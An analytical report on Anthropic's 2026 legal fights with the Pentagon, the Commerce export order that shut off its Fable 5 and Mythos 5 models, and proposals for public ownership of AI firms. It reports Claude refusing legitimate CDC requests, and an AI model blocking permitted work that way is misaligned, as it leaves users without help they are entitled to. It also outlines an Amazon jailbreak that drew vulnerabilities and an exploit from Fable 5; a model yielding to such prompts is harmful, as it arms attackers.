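In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, turned the demand into general policy by ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

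Dario Amodei explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because he thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

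Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

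### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to retrain a model?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Other parts of the act let the government pay companies to expand production and require them to provide information, a power President Biden used in his 2023 order on AI safety tests. Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

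The act's ordinary use would not have helped Hegseth. A priority order can make a company deliver its product sooner, but he already had Claude and needed it without the two restrictions. Under the regulations for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the beginning. The government could have answered that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that a supplier can't use its own terms to exempt itself from a national-defence law. The government might well have won, particularly in wartime, but no court has ruled on the question.

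An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend. A supplier may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained to choose targets by itself is arguably a new product. The government would reply that the president's power to allocate services is broader than the regulations, and that training models is part of Anthropic's business. Anthropic would probably also argue that it writes the principles that shape what Claude says, so an order to rewrite them might unconstitutionally compel speech.

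Winning in court would not have guaranteed the Pentagon a good model. A judge can punish a company that openly refuses to train one, but would find it much harder to tell whether a retrained model performs badly because the task is difficult or because the engineers didn't try.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But the Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Trump also attacked the company's politics in the post.

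A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon, to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power or give up their military business.

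The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which define a supply-chain risk differently. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had already begun to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if all of them stayed in effect, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

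### What Anthropic could see and change

Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to compile profiles of 10,000 Americans from records of their movements and purchases. If the contract prohibits this but Claude hasn't been trained to refuse, Claude does the work. The Pentagon has broken its agreement, and if Anthropic finds out, it can complain, sue or stop supplying new models. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse such requests, the analyst gets no profiles, even if the contract allows them.

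The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were contractual, and neither side contested before Judge Lin that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Once the company delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

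A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To make Claude Gov behave differently, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it. Anthropic therefore had no control over the version in use, though it had a good deal of control over the next one.

Michael's assessment instead warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he repeated in a sworn declaration that the company could interfere during an operation. A week later, a second declaration omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

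The worry about updates is more serious. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff presumably had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is weak evidence of bad faith, since the agency was using a model meant for the general public, but it shows that a trained refusal can obstruct legitimate government work.

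The Pentagon's testing reduces this risk without removing it. Testers would quickly notice if a model refused every question about missiles, but they could easily miss a refusal that appeared only in a rare combination of circumstances. Other suppliers' models have the same weakness. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

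### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit in Washington. The rest of the case went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The posts of 27 February and the designation under section 3252 | The designation under section 4713 |
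| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No, because it stated its terms openly | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse tasks |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
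| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The restrictions had applied for about two years while officials praised Claude and granted clearances. Nobody in the government raised a supply-chain concern until the press covered the dispute. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. The best evidence against this came from Michael himself, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

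She also found the security rationale hard to believe. In one week Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national defence and then declared the company a danger to it. By April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

The designation had procedural faults too. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work, and Hegseth discussed none in his letters. The department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning the department's contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering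 agencies to stop using its products.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling the risk a "certainty" for this reason. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

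The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to train its contractual limits into Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able" to do this, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas's reasoning concerns the next model, so it doesn't contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not alter the current one.

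The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the case before Lin, the dispute looked much smaller. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a remark to a software vendor, but nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection. A commander could still reasonably wonder whether the company would object to the next operation.

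Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product is a different matter. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Why the rulings differ

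The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which doesn't seem to describe an American company that states its terms openly, while the other statute refers to a "person", which clearly includes such a company. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252.

The courts probably disagreed about free speech and due process partly because the two cases differed in scope. The statutes don't explain the disagreement. Lin had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are hard to describe as procurement decisions. The D.C. Circuit looked only at the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which is closer to what any dissatisfied customer might do. Someone could therefore think the boycott was retaliation and the exclusion wasn't. But Lin also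 found the official reasons for the section 3252 designation pretextual, and that designation affected Pentagon contracts in a similar way to the one the appeals court upheld.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is the weakest part of its ruling. The word ends the list "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate". Judges often interpret a general last item in light of the items before it, and two of the three here clearly describe hostile acts. Extracting data can be innocent, which helps the majority a little. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe other threats. On the majority's reading, a company that programs its drones to avoid airports would also be manipulating their function.

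The majority can reply that the definition is only the first test. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. These requirements would limit the secretary if judges examined the findings closely. The same panel had shown little willingness to do that in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply in wartime.

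### What remains in force

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Contractors can use Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it. Lin's ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider boycott, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. The ruling still lets the Pentagon lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

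Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected that the majority had excused Hegseth's failure to hear the company first, on the ground that a hearing would not have changed his mind.

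The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the new definition covers most companies that configure what they sell. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

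### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

The published wording of OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It also says that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After Sam Altman reopened the agreement, the parties added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

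The weapons clause gives OpenAI much less than Anthropic had asked for, because the limit changes if the Pentagon changes its own policy. The amended surveillance clause comes closer to Anthropic's demand, but what counts as intentional is still open to dispute, and OpenAI may have little way of knowing what happens on a classified network.

OpenAI said it would also rely on technical protection, by running the models in the cloud with its own safety systems. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but his doubt was reasonable, because a filter checks one request at a time and may not detect that the request is part of a surveillance programme.

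These protections also seem hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, OpenAI's models seem to meet the definition too. The Pentagon could still treat the two companies differently because OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's clause.

Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted similar terms, so Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. This weakened any claim that the military could not do without Claude, but it also meant that Anthropic's refusal kept AI out of very few military uses.

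### The argument from elected authority

The legal rulings leave open whether a supplier ought to restrict lawful military use at all. The government's case against it has three premises:

1. In a democracy, officials whom voters can hold to account should decide how the armed forces operate, within the law.
2. The president and the people he appoints are accountable in this way. A supplier's executives are not.
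3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.

So a supplier should not limit lawful military use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises a version of this argument from the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that "[m]ilitary authority and operational control" belong to the president and his department, "not a tech company".

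Amodei agreed with much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The disagreement is mainly about the third premise and what "lawful" covers.

The government's best evidence for the third premise is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If that is accurate, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to wait while executives discussed the request. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since the alternative was no exception. But a blanket rule is easier to plan around than a company's case-by-case decisions, and the Pentagon had good reason to refuse both.

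#### Gaps in the law

Anthropic replies that a use may be "lawful" because legislators considered it and allowed it, or because they never imagined it. Police have always been able to watch a person in the street, but no agency could afford to have someone study every American's movements. An AI model might make that cheap before Congress has debated it. Government agencies can already buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule on them is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a secretary of war can rewrite it.

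Surveillance poses another problem for the second premise. Voters can hold officials to account only if they know roughly what those officials do and can oppose them without fear. Secret surveillance of voters weakens both conditions, so the argument from elected authority is less convincing for that use than for a missile strike abroad.

The government can answer that elected legislators should close gaps in the law. Congress can pass a statute, its intelligence committees can examine secret programmes, and courts can stop unconstitutional searches. A company that fills the gap by contract makes a rule for the whole country without a vote. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike the next supplier's, such as a ban on helping an ally or on monitoring a violent group that the supplier's owner favours. This answer is strong in principle, but Congress may take years to act, and the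 Pentagon's lawyers will be the first to decide what is lawful in a classified programme, often without court review.

#### Freedom to decline a sale

Defenders of Anthropic can also argue that it exercised no authority over the military. Like other sellers, it offered a product for some purposes, and the customer was free to go elsewhere. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was like a manufacturer's refusal to certify an aircraft for a load it hasn't tested, and the company's offer to help the Pentagon change supplier makes the comparison more convincing.

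The comparison works less well once armed forces depend on the product. Planners who have built Claude into their systems can't replace it immediately, so a refusal during a war could do far more damage than an initial refusal to sell. The military also has its own experts, who can test a weapon and decide whether its risks are worth taking. And if every frontier company imposed the same limits, elected officials would have no alternative supplier, though this was hypothetical in 2026 because Anthropic's competitors had accepted the clause. Dependence was a real problem, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it through a transition period, which Hegseth's own order provided.

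#### Punishment or a change of supplier

A third reply accepts the government's argument but denies that it justifies what the government did. If officials should decide how the military operates, they may buy from a company that accepts their terms, but it doesn't follow that they may tell other businesses to stop dealing with the company that refused. A supplier facing a threat that large has no practical freedom to decline a sale. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members now feared similar treatment without warning.

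The government answered that cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from the military's supply chain. Contractors and subcontractors build Claude into their products, so an officer might depend on it without knowing. The America First Policy Institute adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. In November a think tank aligned with Trump also cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

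This answer justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors build. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could have achieved this, and the appeals court allowed a designation for the purpose. But Hegseth's order of 27 February also covered contractors' unrelated work, so a company that sells boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude to write its invoices. Neither the operational risk nor the authority of elected officials justifies that requirement, and Hegseth's lawyers declined to defend it.

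## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the US Department of Commerce barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. The public version came back on 1 July.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

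The US government had helped to test Fable 5 before the release. A person close to the company said the government had also approved it, according to Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic said it amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Fortune (2026) reported that officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day.

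Officials asked to speak to Dario Amodei at around noon on Friday, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to Anthropic. The White House says it was told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic denies. The AI Daily Brief describes three calls that included Bessent, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent and Cairncross replied that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, and he asked for more time and information.

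A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national-security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Trump adviser David Sacks gave the administration's version the next day, saying that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the government had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The two versions may describe the same conversation, since officials who believed they had an emergency could easily have heard a request for more time as a refusal.

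Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Anthropic disabled both models late that evening.

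### How using a model became an export

US export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. A California chip company that shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer on a work visa is therefore exporting them to Canada. Lutnick's letter applied the same logic to AI models. If that engineer typed a question to Fable 5 in San Francisco, Anthropic needed a licence to let the model answer.

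Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on products that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

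The weak point in the government's legal case is that users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not a copy of the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

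Supporters of the order reply that export controls have always applied to intangible technology. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a frontier model exactly the kind of technology that export controls exist to govern, because it has both civilian and military uses. Commerce could also argue that access to a model lets foreigners copy its abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the machine-readable form of ordinary software is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

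*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument: some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to carry out a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not distinguish those answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

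Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the letter did not require. The company said it did so because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An email address or a payment card doesn't show citizenship, and one business account may serve thousands of employees. Because the order was already in force, Anthropic risked a penalty each time it served a foreigner. If it had been given weeks to comply, it could have collected passports or asked employers to vouch for their staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington.

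Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the order took effect. A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or appeal to a senior official in the same department, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. The 2018 law also exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the department had done so. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

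### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Because the approval covered whole organisations, nobody had to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 remained offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users around the world regained access the next day.

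In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to DW. Anthropic separately published broader commitments, including giving government testers early access to its models and safeguards, along with computing power for their work.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

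Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the letter quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances, so the government, which owns no shares in Anthropic, gained lasting influence over how the company releases its models.

### Who lost access

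For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use models that some of them had helped build. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff might bar the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had tasks stop partway through. Buying Claude through a large cloud platform didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Customers usually had no claim for compensation, since Anthropic was obeying the law. They could still use older Claude models, which limited the damage for those who could switch quickly.

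Allied governments lost access without warning, as did security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. The first users to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list of organisations with access at any time. For a foreign government, such a list is more worrying than the original shutdown. The shutdown also hurt American customers, who wanted it to end, whereas a list can exclude foreigners for years with little harm to anyone in the United States.

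### What other countries can do about it

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August paper from the University of Surrey, that other countries could not free themselves from this dependence for the most advanced models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even national data centres often depend on American companies. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

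They think most countries can afford the more modest option of running models with public weights on computers they control. This would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars and protect sensitive government work from a foreign order. They also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing capacity within regions, and improving basic security, since most successful attacks still exploit simple failings such as unpatched software.

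The fallback would be weaker, at least for cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web-browser component, it never ran arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. It got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

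Public weights are also a less secure fallback than they seem, because the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained. Keeping copies seems more dependable than relying on a negotiated guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no promise of access to the American system was fully credible.

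### Was the order justified?

#### An emergency

Officials had reason to take the report seriously. It came from a company with a large investment in Anthropic, and an American official later said that the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic itself had said that Mythos 5 would attract malicious users. If any subscriber could have unlocked Mythos 5's abilities through Fable 5, waiting even a weekend might have been dangerous.

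Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak did not unlock them. Several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even its small, older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. These are the company's own results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

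The government has not published Amazon's report, the NSA's review or its own tests, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something worse. Officials also reportedly suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, but the evidence is not public, and Anthropic says they never raised this suspicion with the company.

The form of the order also suits the danger poorly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, export law would not have stopped an American criminal from continuing to use the jailbreak, while a hospital in Canada would have lost its tool for finding flaws.

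#### A grudge

The evidence of unequal treatment is fairly strong. Other companies' models had the same weakness and stayed online, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Pete Hegseth, whose department was still in court with Anthropic, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

It is harder to show that Commerce acted out of hostility. Hegseth didn't sign the letter, and Lutnick offered Anthropic a way to get the controls lifted, then lifted them in under three weeks. Another developer also faced pressure. According to Mayer Brown, it said on 26 June that it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. But the government went further with Anthropic by issuing an order backed by criminal penalties.

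#### What Anthropic had asked for

Earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic would then fight the government for doing what the company claimed to want. The reason is that Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Lutnick acted without published criteria, in a letter that did not explain the danger in detail. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

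The order also bypassed the administration's own plan. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that on 2 June Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models by 1 August.

Anthropic's position was therefore consistent, but it can't have been surprised that officials acted on a warning, because it had spent months telling them how dangerous such models could be. Stratechery also makes the stronger point that a later model will be dangerous enough to justify such an order, even if this one was not. Governments will sometimes need to stop a model before there is time for a full hearing. On the public evidence, a stop of a few days while independent testers checked Amazon's report would have been defensible. Two weeks without access for anyone is much harder to defend, under an order that placed the same restrictions on a Canadian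 lawyer as on a Russian intelligence officer.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and informant

Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power and sold its models to cloud customers. Amazon's shares gave it almost no voting power, but a few conversations between its chief executive and government officials led to a worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models within about a day.

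In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Axios asks why Amazon would do such damage to a company it had invested in. Amazon may not have meant to, since it had told Anthropic first and Jassy went to Bessent at officials' suggestion. It also stood to lose money from a shutdown. But Amazon builds competing models and sells cloud services to the government, so it had reason to want officials' goodwill and perhaps to want a competitor slowed. No public evidence shows that either motive played a part.

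Any large supplier could end up in the same position, because it has staff who can test the model and executives who can reach cabinet members. Google and SpaceX also supply Anthropic with computing power, and both make rival models. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a fix. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted by Axios, compares regulation to sport, where the referee must not belong to a team. One remedy would be for the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who already knew Fable 5's safeguards, to review suppliers' warnings before any cabinet member acts on them.

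Anthropic responded by starting to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on added ability, though the simplicity of the prompt might raise its score for ease of use. Officials could check the next warning against this scale. But Anthropic is writing it with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models and build their own. These companies would help define when a competitor's model is dangerous enough to stop.

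## Proposals for public ownership

The US government took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without owning a share in the company. That month, President Trump and a socialist senator were each proposing that the public own part of the AI companies. An owner can collect part of the profits and vote on who runs the company, which a regulator normally can't do. The proposals of 2026 range from a small share of the profits to complete control.

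### OpenAI's offer of 5%

The idea of a government stake in OpenAI came from the company. Sam Altman pitched it to Trump in 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. OpenAI would donate the shares to a new public wealth fund. Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI* reports that Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026 and said the arrangement would make the American public a partner in AI's growth. In July the Financial Times put the stake at 5%. OpenAI also proposed that other American AI companies give similar stakes, according to CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*.

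A person familiar with OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration described them as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). In late November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) still described the government stake only as something Altman had discussed in July. The sovereign wealth fund that Trump called for in a February 2025 order doesn't exist either. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create it.

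Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth about $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, each person would get about $9 a year.

The stake would bring little formal control, even if the shares carried votes, because OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors. OpenAI might gain more from the deal than the public would. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a small equity stake may cost an AI company less than harsh regulation or an antitrust case.

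### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own a 50% stake in AI companies. He argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, songs and computer code, so the public should share in the wealth. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* replies that every new technology draws on earlier work, and that influence does not create ownership. This is a good reply to the argument about wealth, but Sanders also objects to a few billionaires deciding how AI will change everyone's lives, and that objection doesn't depend on who wrote the training data.

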